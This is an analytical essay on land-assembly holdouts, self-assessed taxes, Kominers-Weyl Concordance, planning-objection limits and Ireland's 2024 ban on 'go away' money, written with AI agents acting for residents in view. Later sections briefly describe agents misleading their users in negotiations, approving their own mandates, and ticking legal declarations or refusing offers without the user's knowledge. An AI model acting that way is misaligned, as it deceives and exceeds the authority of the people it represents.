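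The right tax rate is harder to find when a large project is expected. In the earlier example with ten farms, a farmer whose farm is worth 5 can ask for 25, and the airfield will still go ahead about 97% of the time if the others are honest. With a tax of 10% a year, declaring 25 instead of 5 costs an extra 2 in tax and almost certainly brings in an extra 20. To deter this, the rate would have to be close to 100% for that year. An agent that reads every planning notice could raise its user's declared price as soon as a developer showed interest, so owners would have to fix their prices before anyone knew about the project.

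The rate can also be so high that people declare too little. Fennell's *Property Attachments* gives the example of Taiwan, where self-assessed values determined both an owner's tax and the compensation for compulsory purchase. The tax rate was higher than the risk of losing the land, so owners declared values that were too low.

Fennell also doubts that people can put a single price on a home. In one of her examples, five friends live next door to each other. One of them might value her house at $400,000 while the others are there, but at only $100,000 if a developer buys out the other four. If that happens, she has paid years of tax on the higher figure and gets nothing for the loss. Fennell considers the scheme in its present form unworkable for land. She suggests letting the remaining owner force the developer to buy that house too, or allowing purchases only in blocks fixed in advance.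 Communities could also defeat the scheme through planning controls, since a developer gains little from forcing a sale if the neighbours can block construction.

According to a brief from the Mercatus Center, the tax on rejected offers that DeSantis and colleagues tested in the laboratory leads to efficient sales in theory only if the project's value per property exceeds the highest value any owner puts on their property. The airfield fails this condition because it is worth 9 per farm and some farms may be worth 10.

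Krier would charge people who repeatedly name very high prices an "option fee", a regular percentage of the price they claim. At 5%, a resident who claimed a house was worth $10 million to block a development would owe $500,000 a year. Someone who sells only one house in a lifetime could exaggerate once and avoid the fee. But a neighbour who sincerely turned down every developer for thirty years would have to pay, because their claims would look the same as a habitual bluffer's.

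### One offer from the whole street

Krier's bargaining club combines its members' private minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays every member the same amount. This is meant to reward them for reporting those minimums honestly while leaving their property rights intact. It achieves neither aim if the club asks for the sum of the minimums.

Suppose ten residents can each veto a new block of flats. Nine of them would need at least £4,000 each to make up for the noise and lost light, and the tenth, whose garden would lose its sun, would need at least £14,000. Together they need £50,000. If the residents ask for that sum as a group and share it equally, each gets £5,000, which leaves the tenth resident £9,000 worse off than if the flats were never built.

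Members can also gain a little by exaggerating. A member who adds £1,000 to their minimum raises the club's price by £1,000 and their own share by £100, as long as the developer still accepts. The tenth resident has the strongest reason to exaggerate. To be sure of receiving £14,000, they would have to enter a minimum of £104,000, which would raise the club's price to £140,000.

The club could divide the money in other ways, but none of them meets both of Krier's aims:

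| What each member receives | Price to the developer | Result if everyone is honest | Gain from adding £1,000 to one's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal share of the total | £50,000 | The tenth resident loses £9,000 | £100 |
| Their own minimum | £50,000 | Nobody loses | £1,000 |
| The highest minimum | £140,000 | Nobody loses, but the price is nearly three times the harm | £1,000 for the tenth resident, usually nothing for the others |

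The gains in the last column depend on the developer still accepting. In all three versions, a member's own number can affect the price. Membership is also voluntary, so the tenth resident could stay out of an equal-shares club and keep a veto.

### Protecting every owner at the cost of some good deals

The rule of Grossman and colleagues removes this fault by letting buyers set the price. Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2010), in *A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly*, describe an earlier version in plain terms. Applied to the ten residents, it works like this:

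1. Officials give each resident a fixed percentage of whatever price the buyers pay. The percentages add up to 100.
2. Each resident privately tells a neutral broker the least they would accept.
3. The broker divides each minimum by that resident's percentage. The largest result becomes a secret reserve price.
4. Two or more developers bid for all ten consents as a package. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, provided that it is at least the reserve price.
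5. The residents receive their percentages. If the bid is too low, nothing changes and nobody pays anything.

A resident's own stated minimum has no effect on the size of the payment. It can only stop the sale, which helps the resident only when the payment would be too small. Overstating the minimum can therefore block a payment the resident would have been glad to accept, and understating it can force them to accept one that is too small.

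The percentages determine how far this protection raises the reserve price above the actual harm. If each resident gets 10%, the tenth resident's £14,000 produces a reserve price of £140,000. The block would do only £50,000 of harm, but it fails unless the second-highest bid reaches £140,000. If officials knew enough to give the tenth resident 28% and the others 8% each, the reserve price would be exactly £50,000. If they gave the tenth resident 20% and split the rest equally, it would be £70,000. Officials would have to set the percentages from facts that residents can't manipulate, such as each house's distance from the site, because residents who could influence their own percentage would exaggerate to raise it.

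Grossman and colleagues prove that no other rule does better than theirs among strategy-proof rules that protect everyone, need no outside money and satisfy their conditions on dividing the payment. But as the number of owners grows, a worthwhile sale becomes nearly certain to fail. Their rule also needs at least two serious buyers, and everyone whose consent the project needs has to name a price, even one that no developer would pay.

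They also show that no group of owners can gain by agreeing to misreport together, which matters if agents can coordinate, but this result does not cover payments between owners. Suppose the second-highest bid is £100,000 and each resident's share is 10%. Nine residents would gain £6,000 each from the sale, but the tenth would lose £4,000 and so blocks it. The nine could pay the tenth to state a lower minimum, and the tenth could demand up to £54,000. A resident who needed only £4,000 might then claim to need £14,000 in the hope of a similar payment. The secret reserve price makes such bargains harder because nobody learns who stopped the sale, but an agent could announce that its user had done so.

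### Charging people who change the outcome

Concordance, the proposal by Kominers and Weyl, also pays people fixed shares, but it gives up the individual veto. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Officials set each person's share, for example from tax valuations.
2. The developer offers a single sum for everything.
3. Everyone reports the least they would accept. The deal goes ahead if the offer is at least as large as the total, and each person receives their share of it.
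4. Officials then work out, for each person, what would have happened if that person's report had simply matched the average of the others', adjusted for their shares. Anyone whose report changed the decision pays a charge equal to the harm this did to the others.

Suppose the developer offers the ten residents £60,000, split equally. Their minimums add up to £50,000, so the block goes ahead and each resident receives £6,000. Nine of them gain £2,000 each, and the tenth loses £8,000. The tenth could stop the block by claiming to need more than £24,000, but would then be charged £18,000, the total gain the other nine would miss out on. The tenth is therefore better off accepting the £8,000 loss.

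Strategic refusal does not pay either. If one of the nine claimed to need £20,000, the total would rise to £66,000 and the block would fail. That resident would forgo a £2,000 gain and pay an £8,000 charge.

Even a justified refusal can cost money. If the developer offers only £45,000, less than the total harm, the block does not go ahead. It would have gone ahead if the tenth resident's minimum had been the same as everyone else's, so that resident pays a charge of £4,500. The resident is still better off paying this than receiving £4,500 for a loss of £14,000.

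Kominers and Weyl openly accept this weaker protection. Their rule guarantees each person at least the best estimate of their value that can be made from other people's information, which is £4,000 for the tenth resident. More accurate shares would help. With a 28% share of the £60,000 offer, the tenth resident would receive £16,800 and be better off.

In return, many more good deals succeed. Unlike a rule with vetoes, Concordance becomes more efficient as the group grows, provided that people's values are reasonably independent and a few people don't hold most of the shares. This is because high and low minimums average out, so the developer can predict the total. The developer can then offer barely more than that total, so in a very large group it keeps almost all the gain.

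The charge should not simply go to the people who lost out, because they would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Krier's suggestion that people who veto a project should reimburse everyone else has this weakness. In the simplest version of Concordance, money from the charges leaves the group unless officials can refund it without affecting anyone's incentives, and with equal shares they can refund nothing. Kominers and Weyl describe another version that returns all the money by charging people for the harm they would be expected to cause. To calculate that expected harm, officials need to know how likely each possible set of minimums is.

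A more serious weakness is that two people acting together can block a deal for free. If two residents each claim to need a million pounds, either claim alone would stop the deal. Removing one claim would not change the outcome, so neither resident pays. Kominers and Weyl warn that one owner could do the same by splitting a property between two names. A company that supplied agents to several residents on a street could coordinate such claims without the residents talking to each other.

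### Offers that lapse if anyone refuses

Yu gives a simple example of the kind of holdout that Argentina faced. A company owes three creditors 6 each but has assets worth only 9, so each can expect 3. Every creditor who agrees to a restructuring adds 1 to the assets, which would be worth 12 if all three agreed. But if two agree and one refuses, the assets are worth 11 and the company has to pay the refuser 6. That leaves at most 2.5 for each of the two who agreed, less than the 3 they could expect without a deal.

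The company can avoid this with a contingent contract that offers each creditor 3.1 but lapses if anyone refuses. A creditor who refused would get 3, so all three accept.

A company can also use contingent contracts to take nearly everything from its creditors. Suppose it offers each of three creditors one cent if all accept. If anyone refuses, those who accepted can each claim 6 ahead of the refuser. A lone refuser gets nothing, because the other two have a prior claim to all 11. Yu shows that universal acceptance is then the only stable outcome, and the company keeps all but three cents of the 12. Yu adds that such an offer cannot reduce the value of a house in the same way, because the owner's right holds against everyone. A rule that allowed contingent offers for weaker rights, such as claims under a contract, would still need a minimum payment.

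As in Argentina's case, these offers work only if people believe the threat. Yu finds that the threat is more believable when carrying it out hurts only the holdout. Contrary to the usual view, strong property rights can make a deal easier because they leave the proposer less to gain from reopening talks.

A developer could make the threat believable by having software cancel the offer as soon as anyone refused. That would discourage strategic refusals, but not sincere ones. If the ten residents were each offered £6,000 on these terms, nine would accept, but the tenth would refuse because they need £14,000, and the deal would fail. A refusal that an agent sent by mistake would also cancel the deal.

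### Refusing when money is short

All rules that charge people for refusing are harder on those with less money. Suppose two neighbours would each refuse to sell their home for less than £400,000. With an annual charge of 5%, declaring that figure costs £20,000 a year. A surgeon may be able to afford this, but a retired bus driver might have to declare £200,000 and risk being forced to sell for half the price they would accept.

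Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) describes the tax as an attempt to make people who would need a high payment live by what they are willing to pay. These two amounts can differ greatly. The driver truly would not accept less than £400,000, but the declared £200,000 mostly reflects the size of a pension.

Posner and Weyl think the tax could reduce inequality, and if the revenue were shared equally, people with little property would get back more than they paid. But an equal refund would not make refusal any cheaper. The driver would receive the same refund whether they declared £200,000 or £400,000, and declaring the higher figure would still cost another £10,000 a year.

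Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash, even if this is not the best use of the land. On matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would therefore let residents decide by equal votes instead of payments. Equal votes remove the advantage of wealth, but they also remove the individual veto, so they would not help an outvoted resident who lost far more than everyone else.

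Some refusals, such as refusing an operation or a marriage, should have no price. Under a self-assessed tax on medical consent, patients would declare the sum for which they would accept an unwanted operation, pay tax on it, and have to undergo the operation if somebody paid that sum. A higher tax rate or a fairer refund would not make this acceptable, because these rights exist so that people can refuse without having to justify it or pay.

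Many other personal rights create no holdout problem for a charge to solve. Keeping one's records out of a dataset doesn't block anything, so taxing that refusal would mainly limit privacy to people who can afford it. Someone who objects to a planning application in England cannot veto it, so a forced sale would give the developer nothing.

Payment rules fit best where a refusal blocks a deal and the holder mainly wants money. Posner and Weyl expect the tax to be simplest for internet domain names, broadcasting frequencies and leases of natural resources. Homes are harder, because some owners want a better price and others want to stay. Grossman and colleagues' rule is the safest of these rules for a home, since an owner who wants to stay can name an impossibly high price and pay nothing. But an agent that names such a price by default, without asking its user, also pays nothing.

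## Limits on filing, on delegation and on selling an objection

Where a payment rule doesn't fit, lawmakers and public bodies can limit how much people file, what agents may do for them, and how much one refusal can stop. They can also restrict objectors from taking money to withdraw.

### Filing limits

A public body can accept one submission per verified person on each matter. Schmitz and colleagues count over 100 jurisdictions with some form of digital identity, though its quality varies drastically. An identity check stops submissions from invented neighbours, but real people can still submit in large numbers. An agent could ask its user's relatives and friends to lend their names, then write a different letter for each. The check would also shut out people without the right documents and deter tenants who don't want their landlord to see their name on a complaint.

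A yearly cap limits how many objections a person can file across many matters. A resident with five objections a year has to choose which of forty planning applications to oppose, so the council can again infer from each objection something about how much the resident minds. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that a budget of this kind can make people report almost honestly, if they face many similar and independent decisions and the organiser knows roughly how often people feel strongly. Side payments undermine this result, because a strategic agent would save its five objections for the developers most likely to pay. A cap also disadvantages people who live where there is the most development. For data protection complaints in the EU, a simple cap would probably be illegal, since the Court of Justice has ruled that complaints are not excessive merely because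 there are many of them.

A form can shorten a 200-page letter, which neither limit does. It could ask for the ground of objection, the place affected and the evidence, and allow 300 words for each. If a thousand people choose the same ground, an officer can read their evidence together. But an agent can fill in every box, even for grounds its user doesn't care about, such as drainage. An unusual complaint may also not fit any box.

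Officials can also group submissions that make the same point and answer them once. German and Japanese bodies have dismissed consultation responses in batches, which Schmitz and colleagues think was effective. If an office groups letters by wording, an agent can reword them. Grouping by argument is harder to evade, but an agent could still add small differences to make each case look unique, and officials who group carelessly would miss the few letters that really are different.

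All four limits are meant for capacity-consuming claims. They don't help with a blocking refusal, because a co-owner can stop a house sale by refusing just once. Separable refusals such as deletion requests rarely need them, since a computer can process millions of them.

### A flat fee or a refundable deposit

A council could also charge for objections, through either a flat fee that every objector pays or a deposit that it refunds to anyone whose objection raises a relevant planning point, even if the scheme goes ahead.

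Suppose a council is choosing between a £30 fee and a £100 deposit. Sincere residents value being heard at £25. Strategic residents hope that the developer will pay them to withdraw, which is worth £60 to them on average. An objection with a good planning point has a 90% chance of a refund and one with a weak point a 20% chance, so the deposit costs £10 on average with a good point and £80 with a weak one.

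| Objector | Average gain with the fee | Average gain with the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, good point | −£5 | £15 |
| Sincere, weak point | −£5 | −£55 |
| Strategic, good point | £30 | £50 |
| Strategic, weak point | £30 | −£20 |

The fee keeps out both sincere residents and neither of the strategic ones. The deposit does better, but it selects for the quality of people's points regardless of their motives. An agent would therefore search for a good point to attach to every objection, and a strategic resident who had one would get the money back. The council also needs a separate rule for withdrawn objections. If it refunds the deposit, a resident who sells an objection loses nothing, and if it keeps the deposit, the developer can add £100 to the payment. Residents who can't spare £100 for a few months are also kept out, unless the council waives the deposit for them.

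Ireland charges the public flat fees to take part in planning decisions. According to a ministerial answer in the parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2024), these fees discourage frivolous submissions without hindering genuine ones. In the example, any flat fee high enough to deter the strategic residents would also deter the sincere ones, because the strategic residents have more to gain. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid application fees for welfare claims.

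Ontario has moved towards charging only those who lose. Since 1 December 2026, the law has allowed its land tribunal to order the losing side in a planning appeal to pay the winner's costs, according to Davies Howe's *Four Years Later* (2026). Until then, it could do so only for bad faith or unreasonable conduct. The tribunal still has to change its rules before it can use the power, and the law does not set an amount. An unknown bill is likely to deter more people than a £100 deposit, including some with a good case. It may also be unclear who lost, for instance when a landowner wins permission for a smaller building than it wanted.

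### Proof that the user wants the refusal

None of these limits shows whether a person asked for the objection an agent filed. The recipient could require a mandate, a record signed by the user that states what the agent may do and until when. A resident's mandate might cover objections to buildings of more than four storeys within 200 metres of home until 31 December, and exclude any request for money. If the agent filed forty objections under this mandate and only two concerned such buildings, the council could automatically reject the other thirty-eight.

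Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse who should decide whether an agent may use a person's account on an online platform. If the platform can ban agents at will, companies invest too little in building them, because the platform can shut them out later. If users can send any agent they like, companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", which works like this:

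1. A regulator or certifier announces the highest risk that an agent may pose.
2. A company whose agent meets the standard gets protected access. The platform may not turn the agent away merely because it is automated.
3. The agent must also have the user's explicit permission, which the user can revoke, and it may do only what the user could have done by hand.
4. The platform may still exclude any agent that fails these conditions.

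In a simulation with invented figures, the three arrangements lost 19.5%, 17.5% and 9.5% of the best achievable welfare, with certification losing least. But certification beat both alternatives only when the standard was moderately strict, a range covering about 17% of the standards that Zhang and Xu tried. They also warn that a costly or opaque certificate can become a barrier to entry. People who use a small company's agent, or run their own, would then lose access while customers of the largest companies kept it.

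A council's planning portal could adopt the same rule. But the model covers risks such as security, privacy and overload, so an agent could pass every test and still hold out for £450,000 on behalf of an owner who would take £300,000.

Schemes for identifying agents already exist in online shopping. In October 2025 Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses cryptography to let a shop's website tell a Visa-approved agent from a malicious bot. Visa offers the protocol to merchants and independent developers (*Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). Visa said at the launch that the first specifications applied only to its own network. Mastercard has a similar scheme, and Digital Commerce 360 reports in *Visa Mastercard both launch agentic AI payments tools* (2025) that both use Web Bot Auth, a technology from the internet company Cloudflare.

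A shop that knows which agent is calling still doesn't know what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed mandates to show this, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which is developing it alongside a related framework from Mastercard. These mandates cover purchases, so a public body that wanted mandates for objections would have to define its own.

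The British research funder ARIA aims more broadly to let agents securely coordinate, negotiate and verify things with one another. In ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, Obadia (2026) envisions agents as faithful representatives that continually align with their users' preferences. A public testing ground is due to open in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Better verification should expose agents that act without permission. It would not stop strategic refusals, because an agent that faithfully represents an owner who wants the highest price will hold out for it.

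A mandate helps with all three kinds of refusal, since an agent can send an unwanted deletion request as easily as an unwanted objection. The simplest way around this safeguard is a mandate that covers everything, which many users would sign without reading. An agent with access to its user's email and passwords might also approve its own mandate. People who struggle with digital identity systems, who may need an agent most, would find it harder to use one.

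For blocking refusals, the other side could also ask the user to confirm each time an agent turns down an offer, with a specific question such as "The developer has offered £350,000, and you told me you would accept £300,000. Shall I refuse and ask for more?" As with the dice, some owners would probably say no once the bluff was spelled out. The confirmation screen should show the developer's own message, because agents in Pan and colleagues' negotiations sometimes misled their users about the other side. Confirmation suits a single house sale better than a batch of forty objections.

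A weaker rule would only require agents to disclose that they are acting for someone. Officials would then know that a long letter may have taken its sender no effort. But users can avoid disclosure by copying the text into an ordinary email, and officials may give less weight to letters marked as an agent's work, even when the sender needs AI because they have dyslexia or write in a second language.

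Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes making a breach impossible from detecting and punishing it afterwards. A portal can block filings made without a mandate, but it cannot stop an agent from phoning a developer to ask for money. Ghoroghi also wants the basic rules for agents to be harder to amend than ordinary ones, and people to have a remedy when a system wrongly blocks them. Both ideas would suit caps and deposits, because an overworked office could otherwise keep tightening the limits on complaints about itself.

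### Ireland's ban on "go away" money

Unlike objectors in England, anyone in Ireland who has commented on a planning application may appeal against the decision. An appeal takes time, so a promise not to bring one is worth money to a developer. *Law change aims to make go away money claims go away* (The Irish Times, 2024) quotes a Dublin developer who said a man demanded a "finder's fee" of 10% of the site's value and threatened to object if he didn't get it. The developer said such demands were a "regular" occurrence. He is a single anonymous source with an interest in the matter, but he describes the kind of strategic objection that is missing from reports from England.

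The planning board could already dismiss an appeal whose only purpose was delay or payment, according to the Oireachtas record, but asking for payment was apparently not a crime. Newstalk's *Go away money soon to be criminalised under new laws* explains that the existing offence of extortion requires a threat, and that people had rarely considered using it in planning cases.

Section 587 of the *Planning and Development Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission, 2024) makes it an offence to ask for money or another economic benefit in return for not bringing, or for withdrawing, an objection, appeal or court case. The maximum penalty is a €5,000 fine and 12 months in prison. The High Court can also order officials to disregard the objection or dismiss the appeal if the interests of justice require it. That may deter people more than the fine, because nobody will pay them once officials have disregarded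 the objection or dismissed the appeal. A 10% finder's fee on a €2 million site would be €200,000, forty times the maximum fine.

Section 588, also published by the Law Reform Commission, requires everyone who objects, appeals or withdraws to declare that they are not doing so to obtain a payment. People who object or appeal must also declare that they are not trying to delay the development. A knowingly false declaration is an offence. The Journal's *New planning rules restricting judicial reviews to take effect this week* reports that the duty to make a declaration with each submission took effect on 26 November 2026, and that cases validated before then stay under the old law. The ban on asking for payment appears to have started on the same day. Government of Ireland's *Proposed Commencement Schedule for Planning and Development Act of 2024* groups the remaining provisions of that part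 of the Act together, and The Irish Times' *Plan to tackle judicial review delays comes into force alongside other measures* (2026) reports that the Act's remaining sections were due to start then.

A complete ban on such payments would also stop fair compensation. Suppose a hotel extension would cost a neighbour €14,000 in lost light, and an appeal would cost the hotel €40,000 in delay. If the hotel pays the neighbour €20,000 not to appeal, both are better off than with an appeal. Without the payment, the neighbour has to appeal or bear the loss. But the payment does nothing for other neighbours, and if the objection also warned of flooding, the public loses that warning.

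Ireland's ban therefore exempts owners and occupiers who ask in good faith for compensation because a development would reduce their enjoyment of their own property. The exemption does not seem to cover a residents' group that asks for money for a playground. Because it requires good faith, a court has to decide whether, for example, a neighbour who asks for compensation for lost light really minds losing it.

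The required declaration has no such exemption. Read literally, it would prevent a neighbour from withdrawing an objection in return for compensation the neighbour was allowed to request. Courts may interpret it less strictly. Until they do, neighbours have a reason to negotiate before they object, and an agent that monitors planning notices could contact the developer on the first day.

The offence lies in asking, so an agent might also try to avoid making a request by writing that its user is "considering an appeal" and waiting for an offer. A court might treat that as a request, but the developer would have to take the matter to court. If an agent ticks the declaration on its own initiative, it will be hard to show that the user knew the declaration was false.

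Such a ban suits objections and appeals that give people leverage by causing delay. It would make no sense for a co-owner's consent to the sale of a house, which the co-owner gives in return for payment.

### Changing what a refusal can stop

The most direct way to weaken a strategic holdout is to redesign the project so that it can go ahead without the refuser. Suppose 20 flats could share a heating system that costs £200,000 and is worth £13,000 to each owner. If they split the cost equally, each pays £10,000 and gains £3,000. If the lease requires everyone's consent, one owner can demand up to £57,000, which is everything the other 19 would gain. If the system also works with 19 flats, the others can go ahead at about £10,500 each, and the holdout can obtain at most a free connection, which saves the £10,000 share. An agent might try to restore the veto by claiming that the pipes would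 disturb its user even if the flat stayed unconnected. The redesign also removes the veto of an owner who sincerely wants no pipes in the building. It is impossible for some projects, such as an airfield that needs the land under the refuser's farm.

If a project can't be divided, a high threshold of consent can replace unanimity. If each of a hundred owners has an independent 5% chance of refusing, they will almost never all agree, but at least 90 will agree about 99% of the time. Since 1999, Singapore has let large majorities of owners sell whole blocks of flats, normally with 80% in favour, or 90% if the building is less than ten years old. A tribunal can stop a sale that would leave an objecting owner with less than they paid. Under a 90% threshold, one holdout can't block a sale alone, but a company whose agents represented eleven of the hundred owners could.

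Compensating the outvoted owners is difficult. Suppose a sale pays £350,000 per home, plus 20% for anyone who voted against it. The neighbour who would not leave for less than £500,000 receives £420,000 and is still £80,000 worse off. Every other owner would like to vote no and still have the sale pass, because they would receive an extra £70,000. Any supplement should therefore depend on something owners can't change by voting, such as how long they have lived there.

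When claims consume capacity, lawmakers can reduce what an objector gains from delay or from filing many claims. Under the new Irish rules, time that a planning permission spends in court no longer counts towards its expiry, as The Journal explains. An objector can no longer make a permission expire by keeping it in court, although the developer still pays interest during the case.

Some councils in England used to send a planning application to a committee of councillors once it had attracted a certain number of objections. Since 31 October 2026, council officers have generally decided small schemes such as house extensions. A larger application goes to committee only if a named officer and a named councillor agree that it raises significant issues, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation?* (2026). Many objections may draw attention to such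 an issue, but they don't send an application to committee by themselves.

According to Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*, residents can still comment and speak for three minutes if a committee meets. They can no longer ask a local councillor to call an application in to committee. Several councils have voted against implementing the scheme. Reforms in the Australian state of Victoria have met similar resistance. The Point's *The slow demise of democracy and community participation in planning in Victoria* (2026) argues that a new planning law has stripped communities of opportunities to take part in local decisions.

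A council can still measure residents' support for a scheme by interviewing people chosen at random. A sample of 400 would give a result accurate to within about five percentage points, however many letters the council received. An agent cannot volunteer its user for a random sample, and it cannot answer for its user if the interviews take place in person.
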